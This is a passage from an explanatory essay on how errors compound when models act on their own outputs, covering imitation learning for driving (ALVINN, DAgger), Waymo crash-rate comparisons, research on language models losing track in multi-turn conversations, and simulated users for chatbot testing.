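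This response would defend the claim about conversation by giving up the more general claim about unfamiliar sequences. The obstacle would then be the lack of a reliable way to tell good replies from bad ones, rather than novelty itself. Conversation has nothing like a proof checker. People can judge replies, but they often disagree, and a reward model trained on their judgments also has gaps in coverage.

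## Learning to drive from recordings of human drivers

Driving has no proof checker either, but its failures, such as leaving the road or hitting something, are easy to recognise. It is also clear exactly which examples are missing from the training data. Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. For a car, the inputs are usually camera images and the outputs are steering angles. Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so their recordings contain almost no examples of a car drifting towards the edge or of the steering that brings it back, which the model needs as soon as it makes its first mistake.

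### Recoveries that good drivers never show

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned from 1,200 artificial road images instead of a human driver. The images showed roads from many positions and angles, including plenty of off-centre views, and the correct output for each was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the centre as well as examples of accurate driving.

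In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau reported that the next version learned from a human driver in about five minutes. To supply the missing recoveries, software made 14 altered copies of each camera image, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had been out of position. For each copy, it also calculated a steering direction that would take the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The original and its copies then replaced 15 older examples in a pool of 200. The replaced examples were ones whose steering directions were similar to theirs, so that a long straight stretch could not push all the bends out of the pool. With this training, the van drove at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

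Pomerleau explained that the method needs "training data which is representative of the full task to be learned". The shifted copies fill gaps in coverage by assuming the geometry of a camera above flat ground and a simple model of steering, so they cannot help with gaps that this geometry does not describe. On one dirt road with a ditch on its right, the network learned to drive well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The road surface was hard to tell from its surroundings, so the network had come to rely on the ditch. Every shifted copy showed the ditch on the right, but it was on the left on the way back.

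### How one error leads to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much harm the missing recoveries can do. Suppose a trip consists of T steering decisions, and a model makes a wrong one with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations that the human driver would have reached. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first error at step t spoils that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps in all. The probability that the first error comes at step t is at most ε. Adding up the steps gives

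expected faulty steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, the expected number of faulty steps is at most 50.5. If the model recovered immediately from every error, each error would affect only one step, and the expected number would be Tε = 1.

The figure of 50.5 is too high, because a car that is already off course cannot go off course again. If the chance of a first error is exactly 1% at every step until one occurs, the expected number of faulty steps is about 37. Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is larger because they assume only that the error rate averages ε over the trip. A model that always gets the first decision wrong, but would get the other 99 right if it were still on course, also has an average error of 1%. If it never recovers, all 100 steps are faulty.

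These bounds grow with the square of the trip's length. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 5 faulty steps in a trip of 100 steps and about 20 in a trip of 200. If the car recovered immediately from each error, the expected number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Testing on held-back examples does not reveal this compounding error. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer in a racing game. Its error on held-back recordings was almost the same as on its training data, but it quickly drove off the road when it had control. The held-back recordings came from the same good driving as the training data, so they also lacked examples of recovering from mistakes.

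### Correcting the model while it drives

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect the missing examples, which they called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. A person drives, and a model trains on the recorded images and steering angles.
2. The model drives. For each image that comes up, the person gives the steering angle they would have chosen. The software records this angle, but the car follows the model's.
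3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new model trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times, and the researchers keep the model that does best in a final comparison.

In an optional variant, the person drives some of the time in the early rounds, because the first models get into situations that better models will never reach.

The data from step 2 are on-policy, meaning that the model's own mistakes determine which situations they contain. To see why this changes the growth from quadratic to linear, let ε now be the rate at which the model disagrees with the person in situations that the model brings about. Let u be the largest number of faulty steps that one wrong decision can add if the person takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the person first drives a whole trip, then the model makes the first decision and the person makes the rest, then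 the model makes the first two, and so on until the model drives the whole way. At each change, the model's new decision differs from the person's with probability ε on average, and a different decision adds at most u faulty steps. After T changes, the average number of added faulty steps is therefore at most uTε. If recovery takes five steps, a 1% error rate over 100 steps leads to at most five faulty steps on average.

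On-policy labels make this bound useful because they let training reduce the error in the situations the model itself gets into. A model trained only on recordings of the person can match them closely and still drive badly in situations that its own driving leads to. On-policy labels still cannot make a mistake recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the rest of the trip, and the bound is quadratic again.

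DAgger also needs a model that can learn the corrections. Ross and colleagues proved that, for a common class of training methods, after enough rounds at least one of the trained models does nearly as well in the situations its own driving leads to as the best single model could do on all the examples collected. If no available model can fit those examples, the guarantee doesn't rule out poor driving.

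DAgger was tested in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A simple model calculated a steering angle five times a second as a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. When the model was trained on human laps alone, the kart fell off three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell. More human laps did not help, because they were all much alike. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after fifteen it never did.

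In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The model trained on recordings of the expert often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in. Models trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then showed which buttons to press there, and later models learned to get free.

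The improvement was smaller when Ross and colleagues had models read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger got 85.5% of the letters right, compared with 83.6% for a model that was always given the correct previous letter during training. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, which still included the image of the letter to be read.

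DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, whatever the consequences, which is a weakness in driving. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so DAgger may learn to drive off immediately. As a remedy, Bagnell describes adding to the data an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each action. This can take far more computation and many more examples.

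### When recordings alone are enough

Later theory shows that Bagnell's lesson, that nobody can learn to drive just by watching someone else, is true only under certain conditions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Foster and colleagues that the length of a task may do no harm if training minimises the log loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, and developers of language models commonly use it too.

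A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that there are finitely many possible actions, that the driver always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one of a million candidate models behaves exactly like the driver. Training selects a candidate that agrees with the driver at every step of 10,000 recorded trips. A candidate that would depart from the driver at some point in more than 0.2% of trips has less than a 0.998^10,000 chance, or about 2 in a billion, of agreeing with all the recordings. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate agrees with all the recordings is only about 0.2%. Until a model first departs from the driver, it receives the same inputs the driver would have, so the selected model will almost certainly match the driver throughout at least 99.8% of new trips, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

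This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. In the simplified case, longer trips contain more evidence about each candidate, so the same number of trips gives a lower error rate per step. An error may still spoil the rest of a trip, but because the error rate is lower, the number of faulty steps grows at most in proportion to the trip's length rather than its square.

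The case for learning from recordings relies on one candidate model matching the driver perfectly. Robots and people differ in what they perceive and how they move, so a perfect match may not exist. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that the model must then make some mistakes, and that it can learn which ones are serious only by interacting with its surroundings. Recordings of an expert who never makes those mistakes don't show how serious they are.

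The case also assumes a finite choice of actions, an assumption that Simchowitz and colleagues drop. When the model chooses between "left" and "right", a low training error means that it nearly always does exactly what the expert does. When it outputs a steering angle, a low training error means that the angle is always slightly wrong, so the model departs from the expert at the first step of every trip. The result then depends on whether deviations grow or shrink. A one-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100. If deviations instead shrink by 10% per step, a new one-millimetre error at every step never adds up to more than a centimetre.

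Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that is stable when left alone and has a smooth, predictable expert. Their proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The corrections that keep one system steady would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Making no corrections would be safe in both systems, but would not imitate either expert. Whichever expert the learner copies, small errors grow exponentially in one of the two systems.

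They built a system of this kind and tested several methods on it. An ordinary imitator's errors grew rapidly. A policy that did nothing and one that acted at random had larger errors at first, but these errors did not build up, and by the end both policies did better than every learned one.

The theorem applies to models whose output changes smoothly with the current input and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Some popular robotics methods don't meet these conditions and did better in the experiment. In one, the model carries out a short sequence of actions before taking in new input, so it reacts less often to its own small errors. Another method, diffusion policies, generates actions from random noise and can vary the randomness with the situation. If the system is unstable, however, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in every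 case.

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation works, with only limited compounding of errors, if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are sufficiently spread out over the possible situations. Pomerleau's shifted images had a similar purpose, since they spread the examples of a driver who kept to the middle across the width of the road. In this theory, the difficulty of learning to drive therefore comes from two things engineers can influence, the narrow range of situations in good recordings and the way a vehicle responds to small errors.

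### From recordings to traffic

Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, met the same problem on city streets. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported that imitation alone was not enough for complex driving, even with a very large set of recordings. They added altered versions of the recorded trips, including some that ended in collisions. They also penalised the model for collisions and for leaving the road, as well as for differing from the human driver. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also by Waymo researchers, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. This helped most in difficult situations that the recordings covered poorly.

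Training in a simulator is a form of closed-loop training, where the model's own actions determine its next inputs. It avoids the most obvious practical problem with DAgger, which is that a half-trained model would have to drive among real people. But it moves part of the coverage problem to the simulator. If simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in, the model may learn to rely on that, even though real drivers do not always brake.

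### Crash rates of driverless cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to the police. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. The study used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Over that period, Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a human driver and people drove 222 billion miles in the same places, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

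Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and include Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were reduced by 95%, to about 3, where Waymo would have expected about 58 from human drivers. These figures include all crashes, whoever was at fault.

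The two sets of results agree closely on injuries overall, but their figures for individual cities measure different things and vary much more:

| Area | Police-reportable crashes, July 2021 to December 2024 | Crashes with injuries, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | −68% | −82% |
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
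| Atlanta | not included | −87% |

The IIHS attributes its figure for Austin, the only increase, to a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's percentages also depend heavily on the human drivers in the comparison. Its estimates of injury crashes for human drivers range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

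The estimates of human crash rates are the weakest part of the comparison. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact, whereas many human drivers never report a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for crashes with injuries, using a national estimate that about 32% of them go unreported, and acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, though it does adjust the human rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. The IIHS study is independent of Waymo, but it also relies on crash reports that operators submit to the government, and the institute says the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

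Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion from this mileage. A fleet with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles could still have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Human drivers in the United States average roughly one death per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record over this distance would barely distinguish the fleet from human drivers. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

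Waymo's comparison is also limited to five urban areas without long snowy winters, and it leaves out freeways. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The crash rates do not show how well imitation works by itself, because they measure the whole service, including its sensors, its software and the company's choice of streets.

### Mathematical proof or fewer accidents

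Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which they consider unattainable where complex systems are involved. No crash record could meet that standard. Rapaport quotes the passage, but his own test is whether driverless cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He adds that the total is what counts, even if driverless cars have some new kinds of accident.

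Waymo's cars pass Rapaport's test where they operate, by a wide margin for injuries. Traffic has most of the features that Landgrebe and Smith associate with complex systems, including many interacting parts, dependence on context and changing surroundings. If those features made useful reliability impossible, the cars should not have had a lower crash rate than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that nobody has proved the cars safe, but nobody has proved human drivers safe either, and a city that insisted on proof would have to ban both.

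A proof could also show only that a car never hits anything as long as other road users behave as the proof assumes, for example by never braking harder than a certain limit. The only way to learn whether real people behave that way is to observe them, which brings back the problem of incomplete samples. Proofs can still be useful for parts of the system, such as a rule for keeping a safe distance.

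A better reason to want more than a low average is that cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. If a city introduced a new kind of temporary road sign that the software misread, every car in the fleet could fail on the same morning, and millions of safe miles driven before the change would not show how much harm this could cause. Landgrebe and Smith warn about this kind of missing coverage. Rapaport's test does not detect it in advance, because the test counts accidents that have already happened.

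Operators can reduce this danger without proving anything, by introducing cars to a new area gradually, comparing crash rates again after each change, and withdrawing the whole fleet if something goes wrong. A car in an unfamiliar situation can often slow down or stop, which gives an error less time to grow, although stopping is dangerous on a fast road. Operators also decide where their cars drive, so they can keep the deployment distribution close to what their data cover. This helps explain how the cars can be reliable without a representative sample of all driving, but it also means their record does not show that the same system could drive safely everywhere people do.

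## Chatbots when a request unfolds over several turns

A chatbot rereads its earlier replies before writing each new one. A wrong guess in its first reply can therefore mislead it in its fifth, much as a car's first steering error takes it to a position not shown in its training recordings. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse language models do when a user explains a task over several messages instead of one. They first released it in May 2025, and it won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

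### One problem in five messages

The researchers took existing test questions, each with all its details in one message, and split each one into parts. One was a school maths problem about how long a boy named Jay needs to build a pile of 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after five hours.

Laban and colleagues divided this problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

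1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, a model might reasonably answer "three hours". The fifth piece makes that answer wrong, so the model has to discard it.

The experiment had three main conditions. In FULL, the model received the original problem in one message. In CONCAT, it received all the pieces as a list in one message. In SHARDED, it received at most one piece per message and replied after each. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user in most tasks, choosing whichever piece best fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming.

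The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Each task had around 100 instructions. Fifteen models attempted nearly all of these instructions ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation received the score of the best answer the model gave at any point. Models therefore had several chances at each problem in SHARDED, but only one in the other conditions.

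### How the 39% is calculated

Laban and colleagues describe in their introduction a fall from 90% in single messages to 65% over several turns, which is 25 percentage points. They also summarise the same result in their headline figure, an average relative loss of 39%.

The 39% loss is an average over all 15 models. GPT-4.1's score for Python functions, for example, fell from 96.6 in FULL to 72.6 in SHARDED, so it kept 75% of its original score. It kept 49% for database queries, 66% for tool calls, 52% for captions, 77% for maths and 50% for summaries. These six shares average 62%, so GPT-4.1's loss was 38%.

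This method gives each task equal weight, however low its starting scores. GPT-4.1's summaries lost only 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, but this counts as a loss of about half. The scores in the detailed results are also lower than those in the introduction, averaging about 66 in FULL and 40 in SHARDED across all models and tasks.

The rewording of the problems explains little of the loss, because models in CONCAT kept 95% of their FULL scores on average. (The researchers had already discarded any instruction for which the list version scored less than 80% of the original in a trial.) The loss came mainly from receiving the pieces one at a time. This did not lower scores in a translation task where each message added two more sentences to a document. The new sentences did not change how to translate the old ones, so an early answer never became wrong.

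### Best runs and unlucky runs

Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each problem to see whether it had lost the ability to solve the problem or only the ability to solve it every time. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a problem, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Models could therefore often still do the task in a good run.

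However, aptitude and unreliability are crude measures for problems with only right and wrong answers. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in three. Neither measure would change if the success rate fell from 80% to 30%, a drop that would be serious for any user. The small loss of aptitude therefore means only that success remained possible, and ability may still have fallen a lot.

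Some of the variation between runs remained even without deliberate randomness. A model's "temperature" setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. With this at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points in FULL but still about 30 in SHARDED, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models are not perfectly deterministic even at this setting, and one different word early on can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

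Laban and colleagues also split 31 longer instructions into two to eight pieces. Splitting them into two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points, and splitting them into eight raised it to 71. Much of the increase therefore came from simply having a second message, since small errors that accumulated steadily would have produced a more even rise.

### Newer models

The team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder says the new figure compares CONCAT with SHARDED, whereas the original 39% compares FULL with SHARDED. The original models lost roughly 36% when measured against CONCAT.

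Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted four of the original tasks and tested eight models, some of them recent and others small or old. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. They scored only the final answer, a stricter rule than counting the best one. Two of the strongest models did very differently from task to task:

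| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

Five of the eight models, including both in the table, had database scores between 42% and 43% over several messages, although they differ greatly in size and origin. Such close agreement suggests that part of the loss comes from something in the test that affects them all, such as the wording of the pieces or the way the scoring treats extra columns. The scores therefore probably don't measure only how well each model follows a conversation.

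*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found much smaller losses when later messages only added two details held back from each task, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% in school maths, from 80% to 76% in database queries and from 65% to 46% in web research. It probably helped that the information came in fewer pieces than in Laban's test, and that the openings made it clear the earlier request still stood.

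Chatbots found changes of plan harder to handle. When the user also revised details and switched from one task to a related one, making six changes in all, GPT-5.5's maths score fell to 80.5%. Switching tasks caused most of the drop. After each turn, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. Its answers were right 98% of the time after two added details, but only 82% after two switches.

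Even a change that the user rejects can lead a chatbot to make errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a customer buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then decides against it. The correct price is still that of four bags. Across the eight models, rejected suggestions lowered scores by 8 points compared with the same conversation without them. About 60% of the new errors contained the rejected detail. Putting the suggestion and its rejection into a single message lowered scores almost as much, by 7.5 points, so this weakness does not depend on having several turns.

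A model's performance with one message is a poor guide to its performance with several. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models lost accuracy when the pieces of a request arrived one by one, and a Grok model had the highest single-message score but not the smallest loss. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), where models had to ask for the missing facts in arithmetic problems, GPT-5-mini stayed stable and Gemini-3-Flash changed little. Spreading a problem over a conversation therefore does not inevitably reduce performance.

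### Why models lose track

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models answering too early. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Correct Python programs were also 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL, as if models had kept adding to an earlier solution when they should have started again.

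The comparison between early and late answers shows only a correlation, because the problems on which a model guesses early may also be harder. The researchers tried to change the behaviour directly by telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out information and that it could ask questions, but its average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

Repeating the user's information worked better. In one variant, the user ended by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces of information again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. It had scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. Answers that were already right still counted, so the extra message should have raised the score to at least about 90.9 if the earlier replies had done no harm. The 14-point gap is good evidence that models have difficulty ignoring what they have already written.

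Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead argue, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models guess what an average user would want when the actual user wants something else. They express this as a sum over the user's possible intentions, like the earlier sum over a listener's possible interpretations. Each term multiplies the model's ability to carry out a known request by its ability to work out what the request is. They argue that models fail at the second because people leave out what they consider obvious, and that larger models cannot recover information that is not there.

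To test this, they placed a second model, a mediator, between the user and the chatbot. The mediator read the whole conversation and rewrote it as one complete request for the chatbot to answer. It followed general rules drawn from five problems per task, each pairing a failed conversation with a successful single message. GPT-5.2's score on four tasks had fallen from 91% to 48.5%, and the mediator raised it to 72.6%.

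This is a large recovery, but it does not support the argument about missing information. By the last message, the user in these tests has stated every detail of the problem, which is why models do well in CONCAT without knowing anything about the user's habits. The argument fits real users better, since they may never mention an important detail. The experiment also does not isolate intention, because the mediator's request replaced the chatbot's earlier replies as well, and one of the mediator's rules was to ignore those replies.

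Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each of those replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy on the split maths problems partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had previously invented a detail and relied on it, or decided early that the problem was impossible.

Huang and colleagues also looked at real chats. In one, a user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, then later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. An automated judge found carried-over errors in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%. For the three most common kinds of error, the researchers replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. All 96 errors disappeared. This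 rules out length alone as the cause, but is otherwise a weak test, because a model cannot copy a mistake from a reply that has been removed.

Removing the chatbot's earlier replies can also cause problems, because some requests refer to them, as when a user says that the second reference in a list does not work. In real chats, hiding all the replies slightly lowered the quality of the chatbot's answers, whereas replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as or better than those based on the full record.

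The next table compares the remedies reported with exact figures. Scores are averages over the Python, database, tool and maths tasks. The last column gives the share of the gap between multi-message and single-message scores that each remedy closed.

| Remedy | Model | Several messages | With remedy | One message | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint that details may be missing | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 60.2 | 93.0 | 3% |
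| Stored memory of the user's facts | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 9% |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
| All pieces repeated at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| Mediator | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

Forgetting is the explanation with the least support. A memory system that looked up the user's facts helped very little, probably because the facts were already in the model's context. The other explanations fit together as stages of one process. A model guesses what the user means (Liu and colleagues), answers too early based on that guess (Laban and colleagues), and then treats its answer as part of the problem (Huang and colleagues).

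Starting over is still the most effective remedy. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the chatbot to summarize everything they have told it so far, then take that summary to a new conversation.

### Whether the right examples are missing from training

These models could solve the same problems when given them in one message, so they did not lack knowledge of arithmetic or databases. They may have lacked practice with incomplete requests, in which a good first reply is a question and a later message overturns an earlier conclusion. If so, their training data covered such requests poorly, and adding suitable examples should help.

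*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to hold off answering while a request was incomplete, and then to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had come at once. Its accuracy on tasks split across several messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. GPT-4o-mini wrote the holding replies for this version. When the small model wrote its own, it still reached 70.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from skills it already had.

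Chen and colleagues trained four open models in a similar way, using two copies of each. One copy, the student, has the conversation and writes the final answer. The other, the teacher, receives only the complete and current request in a single message. At each word of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them, so that the student learns to answer a messy conversation as it would have answered a clear request. Chen and colleagues describe another 2026 method, MAIGO, as a variant in which the guidance comes from a cleaned-up version of the conversation.

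The data here are on-policy because the student is corrected on answers it wrote itself, as the driver corrected the car in DAgger. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Ordinary training on matched examples reached 47.4%, so most of the gain came from having relevant examples, and a smaller part from using the student's own answers.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. One model, Gemma-4-26B, rose from 40% to 83% on tool calls, close to the 98% it scored with a single message, but its Python score fell from 76% to 74%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method helps where a model can do the task but loses track of which details are current. A program can also fail because of a mistake in its logic, which better tracking does not fix.

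A remedy that works does not prove what caused the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that developers train chatbots to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. A model could learn from this to answer at once, even if its training data included plenty of long conversations. The cause would then be the rewards, and training on more conversations with the same rewards might make the problem worse.

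Either way, the results bear on Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In their example of Mary and Jack, the seventh remark in a conversation depends on the third. Chatbots handle such dependence badly, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. But after a modest amount of training, the models handled it better on problems they had not seen, which could not happen if examples of conversation taught them nothing about new conversations. All the tasks had checkable answers, and most of the tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so the results are weak evidence about conversations in which nobody can state the right reply.

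### Do small errors doom long answers?

A more general argument, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that long outputs must fail because a language model produces them word by word and any word may be a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then the chance that n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. (The quadratic bound for driving concerned the number of faulty steps, whereas this formula gives the chance that there are none.)

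The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent and never corrected, and both conditions matter a great deal. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but over 500 steps the easy tasks succeed 61% of the time and the hard ones almost never, so about 30% succeed overall. Correction has an even larger effect. If a model with 99% accuracy finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and 500 steps succeed 61% of the time.

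Dependence between errors can also do harm. Huang and colleagues cite a finding from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, that models rely too much on their own earlier outputs and that larger models are no less prone to this. This tendency takes effect only after the first error, so it does not change the chance of a perfect run. But it makes recovery less likely, and long tasks depend on recovery.

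Software agents show that recovery is possible. Tack and colleagues gave models real programming problems in conversations of seven turns, with up to 100 tool calls per turn for most models. GPT-5.5 solved 80% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84%, while each solved 86% when it received each problem in one message. By comparison, if a run used 200 calls and each call had a 1% chance of ruining it for good, only 13% of runs would succeed. Three other models solved nothing in the seven-turn version, and at least some of these failures happened because the models ran out of tool calls. The three-day run that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a still longer example of recovery.

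An agent that writes software can run its program and see error messages, and one that writes formal proofs can use a proof checker, so both can catch mistakes before they spread. In an ordinary chat, the user has to catch them. Simulated users seldom do, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) instructs its simulated user to be "inherently lazy" and to give only minimal information. The formula is therefore a reasonable warning about long work that nobody checks, but it forecasts poorly when errors are noticed.

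### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a serious problem for people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis, because they may write a lot before they mention anything that should change its response.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, is consistent with this concern but cannot confirm it. Models averaged 0.742 on its 299 single-message tasks and 0.685 on its 419 multi-message tasks. The researchers do not attribute the gap to conversation length. The longer tasks may have been harder for other reasons or scored more strictly, and they had no single-message versions for comparison.

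The researchers also tried to measure whether replies got worse from turn to turn, but abandoned the attempt. Clinicians who rated each turn agreed hardly more often than chance, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated only the final reply in the same conversations, the score was 0.64. A better test would give a chatbot the same disclosure twice, once in an opening message and once after a long conversation, and have clinicians compare the two replies. Until such results exist, the advice to start a new conversation offers little protection, since a person in distress is unlikely to notice that the chatbot's replies have got worse.

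## Training and testing chatbots against simulated users

Laban and colleagues could run more than 200,000 conversations because a language model played the user. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5 to $7 on each conversation with a person and about 10 cents on each simulated one. At those prices, Laban's experiment would have cost more than $1 million with people. Developers also train chatbots against simulated users, partly to save money and partly because recorded conversations lack information that a chatbot needs in order to learn from its own replies.

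### Replies that nobody recorded

Suppose a record shows that a user asked for help planning a weekend in Rome, the chatbot asked about the budget, and the user answered "€400". A new chatbot in training suggests three hotels instead of asking about the budget. The user might have picked one, complained about the prices or left, but the record can't show which, because the user never saw the hotels. Each recorded conversation is one path through a tree of possible conversations, and every different reply from the chatbot starts an unrecorded branch.

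In the earlier notation for histories, the record contains samples of P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) only for the reply a₁ that the old chatbot gave. Pomerleau used geometry to fill a similar gap in recordings of drivers, but no formula gives a traveller's answer to a list of hotels. A large collection of conversations helps, since some other traveller probably did receive such a list, but that traveller may have had a different budget and asked in a different way.

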